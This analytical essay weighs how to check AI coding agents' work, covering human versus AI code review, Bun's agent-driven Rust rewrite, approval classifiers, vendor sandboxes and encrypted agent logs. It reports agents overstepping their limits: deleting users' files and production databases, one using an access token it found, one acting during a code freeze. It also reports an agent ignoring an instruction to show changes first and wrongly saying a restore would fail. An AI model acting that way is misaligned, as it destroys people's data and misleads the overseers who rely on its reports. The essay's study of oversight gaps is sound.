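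Some files that an agent can change don't appear in the diff. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to running agents in the company's sandboxes, gives the example of Git hooks. These are small programs that Git, a version-control system, runs automatically when a developer does something routine, such as saving a change to the project's history. The `git diff` command doesn't cover the folder where they are stored. If a sandboxed agent has direct access to the developer's project folder, it can add a harmful hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the developer saves a change. Docker advises developers to inspect the hooks folder separately and to treat an agent's work like a pull request from an untrusted stranger.

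Running the code on the vendor's machines reduces this risk, because Git doesn't send hooks with a branch. A branch can still include other files that Docker warns about, such as build scripts and the settings for automated tests. These files appear in the diff, but they can run as soon as someone builds the program or uploads the branch, so the colleague should read them before trying the code.

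### Reviewers who approve without reading

This assumes that the reviewer reads the change. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything adds no safety and may reduce it, because the developer and the owner will think that somebody has checked. The habit is easy to fall into. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* says pull requests are multiplying faster than reviewers can handle and cites research in which reviewers felt better about approving agents' code even though it left more problems to fix later.

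In the invented example, 20 faults got past the AI reviewer. Suppose the colleague has completely unrelated blind spots but reads only one change in ten. On average they read two of the 20 faulty changes and catch 60% of those faults, so about 19 still go live. That is slightly worse than the check with nearly the same blind spots as the AI reviewer.

Supporters of human review reply that this is a reason to review better. PCI DSS calls code review tiring and recommends reviewing small amounts at a time and monitoring each reviewer's workload. The council's newer AI guidance, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions*, says review processes should account for people's excessive trust in AI output. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, expects anyone who submits an agent's code to check first that it works, keep the change small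 and explain it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* proposes adding another reviewer when a change involves one of the listed choices.

But if a careful reading takes 20 minutes, reviewing the shop's 1,000 changes takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, to catch 12 more faults. That may be worthwhile for changes to refunds but not for changes to the colour of a button. If 150 of the changes affect payments, reading only those takes 50 hours. The shop should select them by the files they change, so that any change to the refund code needs the colleague's approval even if the agent describes it as tidying up.

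*Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that people at companies with far more code can't keep up by reading it line by line. It proposes that they examine independent evidence about the code instead, and use that evidence to decide whether to release it.

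## The case for checking by machine instead of reading every line

Supporters of machine checking agree that an agent's work needs checking, but they think people no longer have time to read all of it. They would have software check most of it and people read only the riskiest changes. The company would release new code to a few users first and return to the old version if something broke.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers were failing to read code closely before agents arrived. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals included no written comment. That share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022 in the same projects, so silent approval was probably already common then. By Reviewsaur's measure, changes of over 1,000 lines got a quarter as much attention per line as medium-sized ones. However, a reviewer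 can read closely without commenting, and Reviewsaur benefits from findings that review is poor because it sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on the code they approve.

Agents have added to the review load. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Half said each developer opened at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

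### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, has worked at Anthropic since the company bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says this took 11 days, with one engineer in charge and up to 64 agents working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

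If we assume a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, the reading time still depends on which version's lines we count, because the Rust version is longer than the original.

| What the reviewer reads | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The original Zig code, without comments | 535,496 | 1,339 |
| The Rust code as of July 2026 | about 780,000 | 1,950 |
| All lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 | 2,523 |

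A reviewer who reads for six hours a day can read for 66 hours in 11 days, so about 38 reviewers would have had to work alongside the agents to read the merged change by the time it was finished. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take more than three hours to read. Reading twice as fast would halve these figures, but one engineer's project would still need about 19 full-time reviewers.

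Ten engineers could still have read all the code in eight or nine weeks. That is perhaps half the labour of writing the program by hand, so the company would have lost much of what it gained from using agents.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the old and new versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and he checked that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

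AI reviewers examined the code before that. For each piece, one agent wrote the Rust version and two other sessions of Claude looked for faults. In Sumner's example, the reviewer saw only the diff, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. It found a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a block of memory to a library that would free it later, but Rust would free the same block immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

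When a fault kept coming back, Sumner changed the instructions rather than the code. For instance, when agents began writing long comments to defend awkward workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. Within hours, the agents stopped producing them.

Checking continued after the merge, with Claude carrying out 11 rounds of security review. Bun's team also uses fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of strange inputs to the code to see what breaks. The fuzzer ran 100 billion times on the parts of Bun that read files and other input, which led to about 15 pull requests that people review.

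Nineteen known regressions, meaning faults that the old version didn't have, still got through, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that checked a result and also performed a necessary step. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the step was missing there even though the developers' own version worked. Another regression cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

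Nineteen is very few for a million new lines, even if users find more, and Sumner says the new version fixes 128 old bugs. But the project was unusually well suited to machine checking, because the old program already defined the right behaviour in almost every case. By contrast, the web shop's old program handles refunds wrongly, so somebody has to say what a correct refund is. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, so the project doesn't show what machine checks achieve without any human reading.

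### What each check would make of the refund bug

Under the shop's faulty fix, a buyer pays €30 for a shirt, gets €10 back because the parcel was late, then returns the shirt and gets another €30. Some kinds of machine check would be more likely than others to catch this.

Tests miss the bug unless someone writes a case with a late parcel. They are best at showing that a change has broken something that used to work, so they suited Bun well.

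Static analysis examines code without running it and can rule out some kinds of fault throughout a program. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects code with certain memory errors. Sumner chose Rust because many of Bun's worst bugs were of that kind. About 4% of Bun's Rust code, however, is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can do things the compiler can't verify. An analysis tool might warn the shop that its oldest orders have no `amount_paid`. It wouldn't flag the €30, because code that pays out €30 is valid. Fuzzing that looks only for crashes has the same limitation.

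A formal proof covers every possible case, including those nobody thought of, but it proves only the rule that somebody wrote down. Let *p* be the price the buyer paid, *g* any earlier refund and *r* the refund for the return. If the shop asks for a proof that *r* ≤ *p*, the faulty code passes, because the €30 refund is no more than the €30 price. If it asks for a proof that *g* + *r* ≤ *p*, the proof fails, because €10 + €30 is more than €30. Whoever wrote the second rule had to remember that an order can have more than one refund, but didn't have to know about late parcels. This is an advantage over tests written one case at a time, though the shop could get part of it with less effort by testing the same rule on thousands of random orders.

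An AI reviewer could catch the bug if the shop's policy on late parcels is somewhere it can read.

With a staged release, the shop sends a small share of its returns through the new code and watches what happens. Suppose it has 200 returns a month and sends 20 of them through the new code in the first month. If 1% of returns are on orders that already had a late-parcel refund, the chance that none of the 20 triggers the bug is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even if one does, nothing crashes, and few buyers complain about receiving €10 too much. Staged release is much better at catching frequent, obvious faults, such as a checkout page that won't load.

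Rollback, which means going back to the previous version of the code, limits the damage once someone has noticed a fault, but it doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out.

### How well AI reviewers do

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human reviewers. It covers 278,790 review conversations, each attached to a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects on GitHub. Many contained a suggested edit that the code's author could accept unchanged. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed that line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and the change stayed in the merged code.

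Authors adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' 88,011 suggestions and 56.5% of the human reviewers' 25,673. They therefore adopted about as many suggestions from AI (14,600) as from people (14,500), but didn't use some 73,000 others from AI.

AI did even better relative to people on suggestions about defects, with about 5,500 adopted against 330. The human figure probably understates what people found, because they more often describe a problem in words and leave the author to write the fix. On a broader measure that includes such comments, 47.6% of human reviews of human-written code led directly to a related change, compared with 24.5% of AI reviews of such code.

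The researchers also examined 383 unused AI suggestions. The most common reason, in 28.7% of cases, was that the suggestion was wrong. In another 24.0%, the code's author fixed the problem in a different way, so the AI reviewer may well have pointed to a real fault. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful even if few of its suggestions are adopted, though somebody has to sort through the bad ones.

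Human reviewers also asked questions, which the AI reviewers rarely did. When people reviewed human-written code, they asked for an explanation in 31% of their opening comments, such as why the author was removing a component. More than 95% of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Suggestions in which people shared knowledge of the project had the highest adoption rate, at 75.8%. A colleague would bring up the late parcels with a question like "what happens if we've already refunded part of this?"

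These conversations took place between 2022 and November 2025, before the model that Sumner used was released. GitHub's records don't show which version of an AI reviewer wrote a comment, so the study can't compare newer versions with older ones.

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, a smaller study presented at the software research conference MSR 2026, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues compared merge rates for AI-written pull requests that received comments but no formal verdict. Of the 281 reviewed only by automated tools, 45.20% were merged, compared with 68.37% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. The researchers then searched the comments on the 98 tool-reviewed pull requests that authors or maintainers had closed without merging, using keywords for important problems such as crashes and security holes. In 60.2% of these pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments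 raised anything important by that measure. They conclude that noisy AI feedback contributes to the failure of pull requests.

The data don't establish that. The study didn't analyse the comments on the 127 merged pull requests, and those comments may have been just as noisy. A pull request with only automated comments may be one that no maintainer cared about, and it would then have failed regardless of the comments. The most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, which is a different kind of tool from an AI model that reads a diff. A low merge rate could also be a good sign if the rejected changes were bad. The study is better evidence that people still decide what gets merged than that AI reviewers miss faults.

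### Approval by classifier

Some products also automate the decision about whether an agent may take its next step. Genie Code, an agent from the data company Databricks, writes and runs code to analyse a customer's data. By default, an AI classifier approves actions that carry out the user's request and is supposed to block those that go beyond it. Users can instead have Genie Code ask them before it runs anything.

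*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar option called auto-review. Before acting outside its sandbox, Codex sends the planned action and some recent context to a subagent. The subagent can approve a low-risk action without interrupting the user, and a high-risk action if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Separate rules list harmless commands that need no approval and dangerous ones that Codex must not run or must ask about.

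The subagent would probably let the agent working on the refund bug download a testing library, but it should stop the agent from uploading the customer list to an unfamiliar address. This spares the developer many routine questions, but the subagent judges whether an action is safe and authorised, not whether the code is right. The developer asked for the refund file to be edited, so the subagent allows the edit even though it contains the faulty line.

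This matters more with Genie Code, because much of what it writes may be throwaway code. A program that counts the shop's overpaid buyers but skips gift-card orders still carries out the owner's request, so there are no grounds for the classifier to block it. Databricks tells users to "review and test AI-generated code before you run it", but under the default setting, Genie Code can run the code before they have had a chance to. To follow this advice, users have to change the setting or tell Genie Code in the prompt not to run anything.

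### When the reviewer comes from the same product

Machine checking is weakest on independence. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Most of them presumably don't rely on that alone, since 82% of respondents said developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which catches false alarms but not faults the tool missed.

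On GitHub, too, AI reviews often come from the same product that wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in public projects between January 2024 and April 2026. It found AI reviews on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, though it could count only agents that left an identifiable trace. In 84% of the AI-reviewed pull requests, at least one review came from the product that had written the code. The figure was 95.7% for those written by GitHub's Copilot and 0.5% for those written by Claude Code. Such differences may simply depend on whether a product comes with its own reviewer.

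Three of the four products with enough data wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code, and the fourth wrote about the same number. One might expect fewer comments if the products were lenient with their own work. However, a few heavily discussed pull requests account for most of the difference, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of change. Comment counts also don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Different products may use the same model, so a review by another product isn't necessarily a second opinion.

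More direct evidence of bias comes from work other than code review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. Tasks in this series have included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These are matters of judgement, and the bias may be smaller where a test can prove the model wrong, for example by showing that a €40 refund on a €30 shirt is too large. Deciding whether a code change is clear enough, or good enough to ship, is closer to the tasks Epoch used.

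Sumner's arrangement deals with part of this problem. A reviewer that sees only the diff and is told to find faults can't be swayed by the writer's explanation. It may still have the same blind spots as the writer, as in Song's experiment with planted errors. In Bun's case, the compiler and the old tests were more independent than the AI reviewers because neither depended on Claude's judgement. The shop's developer can get some of the same benefit by writing the rule *g* + *r* ≤ *p* before the agent starts and not letting the agent change it.

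### A trial that would test the claim

None of these studies counted how many faults reached users under machine checking and how many under human review. A field trial could do so. A company would run tests and an AI reviewer on every change, then have a person read half of the changes, chosen at random. Over the next six months, engineers who didn't know which changes a person had read would trace each production fault to the change that caused it. They would also record what each fault cost and how many hours the reading took.

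The trial would have to be fairly large. In the invented example from the previous section, 20 faults per 1,000 changes got past the AI reviewer, and a careful colleague with unrelated blind spots reduced that to 8. The company would need about 1,500 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large software company could run such a trial, but the web shop couldn't do it alone. If the colleague read only one change in ten, the difference would be much smaller, and the trial would need more than 200,000 changes per group.

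Machine checking would be justified if about as many faults escaped in both groups and they cost about as much to fix. The cost matters because the extra faults in the machine-only group might mostly be like the refund bug, rare and dependent on something nobody wrote down. A company might then reasonably let machines check changes to button colours and have a person review changes to payments. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes already ship without human review, but that he would send changes to payment code to an engineer responsible for that area.

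Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a quicker experiment, in which researchers plant known faults in realistic pull requests and compare reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related one or an independent one. This would measure shared blind spots directly, but it would be less informative about the late parcels, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of.

Most companies don't seem to collect the data a field trial would need. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, while 30% said theirs track how much text their AI tools process.

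## Whether the vendor's sandbox contains the damage

An agent can damage the customer's systems, leak the customer's data, or harm other customers and outsiders. Public incidents so far suggest that running the agent on the vendor's machines protects the files on a developer's laptop well but protects databases and passwords less. It also adds a risk, because one flaw in a shared service can expose every customer at once.

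### Files on the developer's own computer

In July 2026, developers who ran Codex on their own computers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model reported that it had deleted data without being asked. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several cases. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database when the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted.

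Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI, described the usual cause in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. A setting called `$HOME` holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to change it to a temporary folder but mistakenly deleted the personal folder instead. This happened mostly when users ran Codex with full access to the computer and without the sandbox or auto-review, the subagent that checks risky actions.

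In a vendor-hosted sandbox, the same mistake would delete the personal folder of a container that the service would have discarded anyway. The web shop would lose the agent's unfinished work on the refund bug, but the developer's laptop would be untouched.

However, Codex also has a sandbox for laptops, and according to Vaughan none of the reported deletions happened inside it. These cases are therefore evidence for using a sandbox, wherever it runs. The advantage of hosting is that a developer in a hurry can't turn the sandbox off.

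Even the evidence for the local sandbox is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI hasn't said how many sandboxed runs there were. If something never happens in *n* runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. No deletions in 3,000 runs would be compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, while none in 3 million would be very reassuring.

A possible exception also appears in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One user wrote that a friend's Documents folder emptied on 22 September, the day the friend first used the Codex desktop app on a Mac. The user said they had not turned on full access. This single report is unconfirmed, and something else may have deleted the files.

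### Databases within the agent's reach

A sandbox protects a production database only if the agent inside can't log in to the database. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for over 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

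The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program requested the deletion directly, it took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to direct requests.

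Vendor hosting might well have prevented this, because a hosted agent normally gets a copy of the code but not the rest of the developer's disk. It wouldn't have helped if the token was in a file in the codebase, or if PocketOS had given the agent the token so it could publish changes.

In the best-known hosted case, an agent could delete live data because the vendor had connected it to the production database. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was building an app on Replit when the company's agent deleted the app's live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in production was supposed to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production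 ones.

An app builder has to create this separation itself. A shop that hosts its website elsewhere already has it, but would lose it by putting the production password in the agent's sandbox.

Lemkin and PocketOS both got their data back. Replit's agent told Lemkin that restoring the database wouldn't work, but he tried it and it did. Railway initially gave PocketOS a similar answer, Tom's Hardware reported. Railway says the deletion also made the backups look unavailable on its website. The company keeps additional disaster-recovery copies at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

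Good backups can thus let a customer recover when a sandbox hasn't helped. The web shop needs a copy of its orders that can't be deleted with any password the agent can get, and it can keep one without an AI vendor's help.

### Leaked data

Running the code on the vendor's machines can make leaks less likely, because the vendor can keep passwords out of the sandbox and limit its network access. But it also puts many customers' code, conversations and access tokens in one company's systems.

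In April 2026 a security researcher reported that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' code, database passwords and conversations with the AI. The Stack reported that Lovable blamed a change to its servers in February, which had accidentally made the conversations on projects marked "public" readable again. Many users had taken "public" to mean that people could see the finished app, and some may have pasted passwords into the chat. Lovable denied that this was a data breach.

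Outsiders had first reported the problem to Lovable much earlier, on 3 March, through HackerOne, which handles such reports for software makers. HackerOne's staff thought the conversations were meant to be visible and closed the reports. Osika, Lovable's chief executive, wrote that his team learned of the incident from the social network X because Lovable's own disclosure process was broken. The team then deployed a fix within hours.

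The AI laboratories' services have had flaws too. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a data leak in ChatGPT's code sandbox. Users had no sign of the leak, which OpenAI fixed in February 2026. In March, the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in hosted Codex that could have exposed customers' GitHub tokens, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

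Other leaks don't require a flaw. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Axios checked several itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. The platforms also objected that users choose whether an app is public, but according to the researchers, some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The owner of the web shop, who just wanted a page for looking up orders, might never look at that setting.

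Moving the sandbox to the customer's own cloud account doesn't necessarily cut off its internet access either. According to flyingpenguin's *US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken*, Google's sandboxes block internet access unless the operator turns it on, while Amazon's setup for running Claude Managed Agents in a customer's account allows open access by default. Amazon's sandbox also has to connect to Anthropic to get its work. A customer who chose Amazon's setup for security and left the network settings alone could therefore end up with a more open sandbox than Codex cloud's, which has no internet access by default while the agent works.

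### One flaw and many customers

Base44, an app builder owned by the website company Wix, had a flaw in July 2025 that let strangers into its customers' private apps. The security company Wiz found that Base44's servers did not properly check whether an app was private before letting someone register for it. Wiz confirmed the problem on several companies' apps, including some used for internal chatbots and personnel work. These companies could have been exposed without making any mistakes themselves, because they all relied on Base44 to check who was logging in.

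Whether sharing a vendor's sandbox is worse than running separate ones depends on how likely each is to fail. Suppose 1,000 small shops each run their own sandbox, and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. About 20 shops will have a leak that year, and the number will almost never exceed 40. If they all move to a vendor with a 1% chance per year of a flaw that exposes every customer, each shop halves its risk, but that flaw would expose all 1,000 at once.

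A single shop should take that offer if it cares only about its own chance of a leak. A bank or public authority that deals with all 1,000 shops may reasonably prefer 20 separate problems a year. Attackers also have more reason to look for a flaw that exposes 1,000 shops than for one that exposes a single shop, so the vendor's risk may rise above 1%.

Local agents can also share a fault. The `$HOME` mistake hit unrelated people within days because they were all using the same model and program. But each of them had to run the agent for it to happen, and most had switched off the protections, whereas Base44's customers were exposed even when they were doing nothing.

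The vendor of a shared service can also fix a flaw for every customer at once. Wix fixed the flaw in Base44 within 24 hours of Wiz's report, customers had to do nothing, and Wix found no sign of abuse. OpenAI released its fix for the `$HOME` fault about a month after the first complaints, and Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) covered it on 20 August. Lovable's hosting let it act as quickly as Wix, but that didn't help during the 48 days when the reports didn't reach the right people.

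Code running on a vendor's machines can also harm people who never signed up for the service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, examines how agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Hosting on the vendor's machines does give outsiders somebody to complain to. Red Access also found fake websites, made with Lovable, that imitated Bank of America and FedEx to trick people into giving away personal information. Lovable began taking them down, which it could not have done if the sites had been on the fraudsters' own servers.

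### Who noticed, and whether reading the code would have helped

| Case | Who noticed | Who else could have | Would reading the code have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 deletions | The users, afterwards | Auto-review, if it had been on | Only if the user read each command before it ran |
| PocketOS | The customer, afterwards | Railway, with a warning or a delay | Perhaps, if the developer read the request before it ran |
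| Replit | The user, afterwards | Replit, by testing what the agent could reach | Only if Replit had made the agent wait for approval |
| Base44 | Wiz | Base44 | Not by a customer |
| Lovable | Outside researchers | Lovable, from the reports it had received | Not by a customer |
| Codex token flaw | BeyondTrust's researchers | OpenAI | Not by a customer |
| Public apps | Red Access | The owners, by opening the app while logged out | Probably not; the owner had to check a setting |

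A colleague reviewing pull requests probably wouldn't have prevented any of these problems. The deletions happened while the agent was working, before there was a finished change to review. The Base44, Lovable and Codex flaws were in the vendors' own software, which customers can't read. The vendors' engineers might have caught those flaws in their own reviews.

Requiring a person to approve each command could have stopped some of the deletions, but it would not have been fully reliable. The request that deleted PocketOS's database contained the word `volumeDelete` and an identification number. A developer would have seen that the agent was trying to delete something, but might not have known that the number belonged to the production database. Someone who watched the agent and stepped in only after deletions began would be too slow. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026)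 reported on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Telling the agent to ask first isn't enough either. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had instructed Replit's agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", but it made changes without showing them first. An approval step is much safer if the agent has no permission to make the change until a person grants it.

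None of this is a reason to drop code review, which is meant to catch different faults, such as a web shop overpaying a few customers by €10. No newspaper or security firm will report an error like that.

The same bias affects the comparison between local and hosted agents. People notice when their files disappear, so deletions on laptops become public. A password leaked from one laptop may leave no trace, and security researchers have little reason to look for it. They do examine shared platforms, where one flaw can affect thousands of customers. That may be why the local cases here are mostly deletions and the hosted cases mostly leaks. Several of the hosted cases are also flaws that researchers found before any known abuse, whereas the local users actually lost files.

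### Counts without rates

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents includes GPT-5.6's deletions of user files. OpenAI described those as "a handful" of cases and extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. These figures don't come with the number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

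For example, suppose a register contains 40 deletions by local agents, from 20 million runs, and 10 by hosted agents, from 1 million runs. The rates are 2 and 10 per million runs, so hosting looks five times more dangerous, even though the raw counts make it look four times safer.

Red Access reported finding 380,000 public items, of which 5,000, or about 1.3%, were sensitive. Because that percentage covers only items that were already public, it doesn't show how often people who build an app on these platforms expose something sensitive.

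To settle whether hosted runs are safer than runs on people's own machines, vendors would have to publish the number of runs in each arrangement, broken down by whether they were sandboxed or had full access and whether they could reach production. Otherwise hosting could look safer only because people keep their riskiest jobs on their own machines. Vendors would also have to count deletions, leaks and harm to outsiders separately, using the same definitions. For each incident, they should state how many customers it exposed, how long it lasted and who noticed it, so that a leak exposing 1,000 customers for 48 days doesn't count the same as one lost folder.

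The Decoder reported that METR has asked for more detail about serious incidents, including which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. Such investigations can explain why a sandbox failed, but the run counts are needed to work out how often that happens.

OpenAI and Anthropic could start by reporting the deletions. Their models receive requests from both local and hosted agents, so they are in a good position to count both kinds of run, at least where customers' contracts allow it. Leaks would be harder to report, because a vendor can't include the ones nobody has noticed.

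## How much of the agent's work the customer can see

A customer can try to find out what went wrong in a single run, even though it can't count incidents across a vendor's whole service. Suppose the web shop has fixed its late-parcel problem and added a test for it. A month later the developer asks an agent to tidy up the refund code, and afterwards the test is gone. The diff shows the deletion but not the reason. The agent may have misunderstood the request, in which case the developer should word the next one better, or it may have followed an instruction that a stranger had planted in a file, which is a security problem.

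The answer may be elsewhere in the record of the run. The customer can read some parts of that record, gets only a summary of others, and holds some as encrypted text that only the vendor can read.

### The record, layer by layer

The diff ends up in the customer's repository, so the developer can read it no matter where the agent ran. Commands and their outputs are also easy to read, because Codex and Claude Code save them in plain text on the developer's machine. On OpenAI's API, when an agent uses one of the customer's own tools, it sends a request to the customer's program, which runs the tool and returns the result. The customer therefore sees both the request and the result, even when a subagent made the request.

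The log usually shows which files the agent read, because the agent has to run a command or call a tool to read a file. The screen may show less than the log. According to MIT's AI Agent Index, Codex displays a summary of its work and has a transcript mode for users who want more detail.

The other layers differ more between products:

| Layer | Codex on a laptop, with the larger GPT-5.6 models | OpenAI's API with subagents turned on | Claude Code on a laptop |
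|---|---|---|---|
| Final diff | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Commands and outputs | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Files read | Readable | Readable | Readable in the log; the screen may show only a count |
| Instructions to subagents | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable |
| Compacted history | Encrypted | Encrypted | Summarised, in plain text |
| Model reasoning | Summarised, with an encrypted block | Encrypted | Summarised at most |
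| Vendor's monitoring results | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The Codex column describes the product in July 2026, and the API column follows OpenAI's documentation from November.

The last row concerns OpenAI's logs for detecting misuse, which can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that rate content for risk. OpenAI says it creates these logs by default for all use of its API. The shop already has its own prompts and responses, but its session log doesn't show whether a classifier rated the session as suspicious. Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's newer monitoring system, sends alerts to the customer, but the Agents API isn't eligible for it.

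### Reasoning and compacted history

A model usually reasons through a problem in text before it answers or calls a tool. Codex shows the user only a summary of this reasoning. A summary such as "removing outdated tests" would at least show the shop's developer that the agent thought the late-parcel test was out of date.

With subagents turned on, the API doesn't provide even reasoning summaries, which OpenAI's multi-agent documentation lists as unsupported. In a comment in one of its sample programs, OpenAI tells developers to keep every agent's output, "including attribution and encrypted reasoning", so that the agents can continue in the next request. The customer's program has to store the reasoning and send it back, but can't read it.

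Even a full log with readable reasoning may not explain why an agent made a change. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Compaction can also make it impossible for the developer to learn why the agent broke an instruction. Suppose the developer began the session with "leave the late-parcel test alone", and the agent deleted the test three hours later. The instruction is still near the top of the log, but before the deletion OpenAI's servers may have replaced the long conversation with a shorter, encrypted version, which may have left the instruction out. The developer can't tell whether the agent disobeyed the instruction or no longer had it, because the log doesn't show what remained in the model's context.

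Claude Code's compaction produces a summary in ordinary text, so a developer can check whether a particular sentence is missing. OpenAI's API turns on automatic compaction in multi-agent mode and applies it separately to the main agent and each subagent, so a run with three subagents can have four compacted histories that the customer can't read.

### How Codex came to encrypt instructions

Codex's main agent delegates work with three tools. `spawn_agent` creates a subagent with a first task, `send_message` sends it more information, and `followup_task` assigns it more work. Before June 2026, the local log contained the text sent through all three. *Codex Is Still Open Source* quotes one such instruction, "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Newer logs contain ciphertext in place of that sentence, which looks like random characters to anyone without the key.

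The laptop never receives a readable copy of the main agent's instruction to the subagent. The main agent's model runs on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt the instruction before sending the tool call to the laptop. Codex saves the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent. The servers then decrypt it and give the subagent's model the plain text. Codex is open source, so anyone can study what it does on the laptop, but it cannot decrypt the instruction.

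*The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged the change on 5 June and released it three days later in version 0.138.0. The change applied only to a newer protocol for running several agents. On 14 July, version 0.144.4 made that protocol compulsory for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Luna, the smallest, kept the older protocol, which leaves the instructions readable.

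Sources disagree about whether GPT-5.5 is still affected. It had forced users onto the new protocol even when they turned it off. The Decoder reported on 15 July that OpenAI had apparently switched it back to readable instructions, but *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed it as affected on 17 July.

Also on 14 July, OpenAI removed the task text from the list of running agents. *Codex Is Still Open Source* cites a code change that clears the previews of encrypted tasks as a sign that OpenAI had removed the readable text from the program deliberately, not through a display fault.

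Much of the subagent's work stayed visible. The local log still showed when the main agent delegated a task, which commands the subagent ran, the output of those commands, what code the subagent changed and what result it returned. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, a user can also use the `/agent` command to switch to a running subagent's conversation and inspect it.

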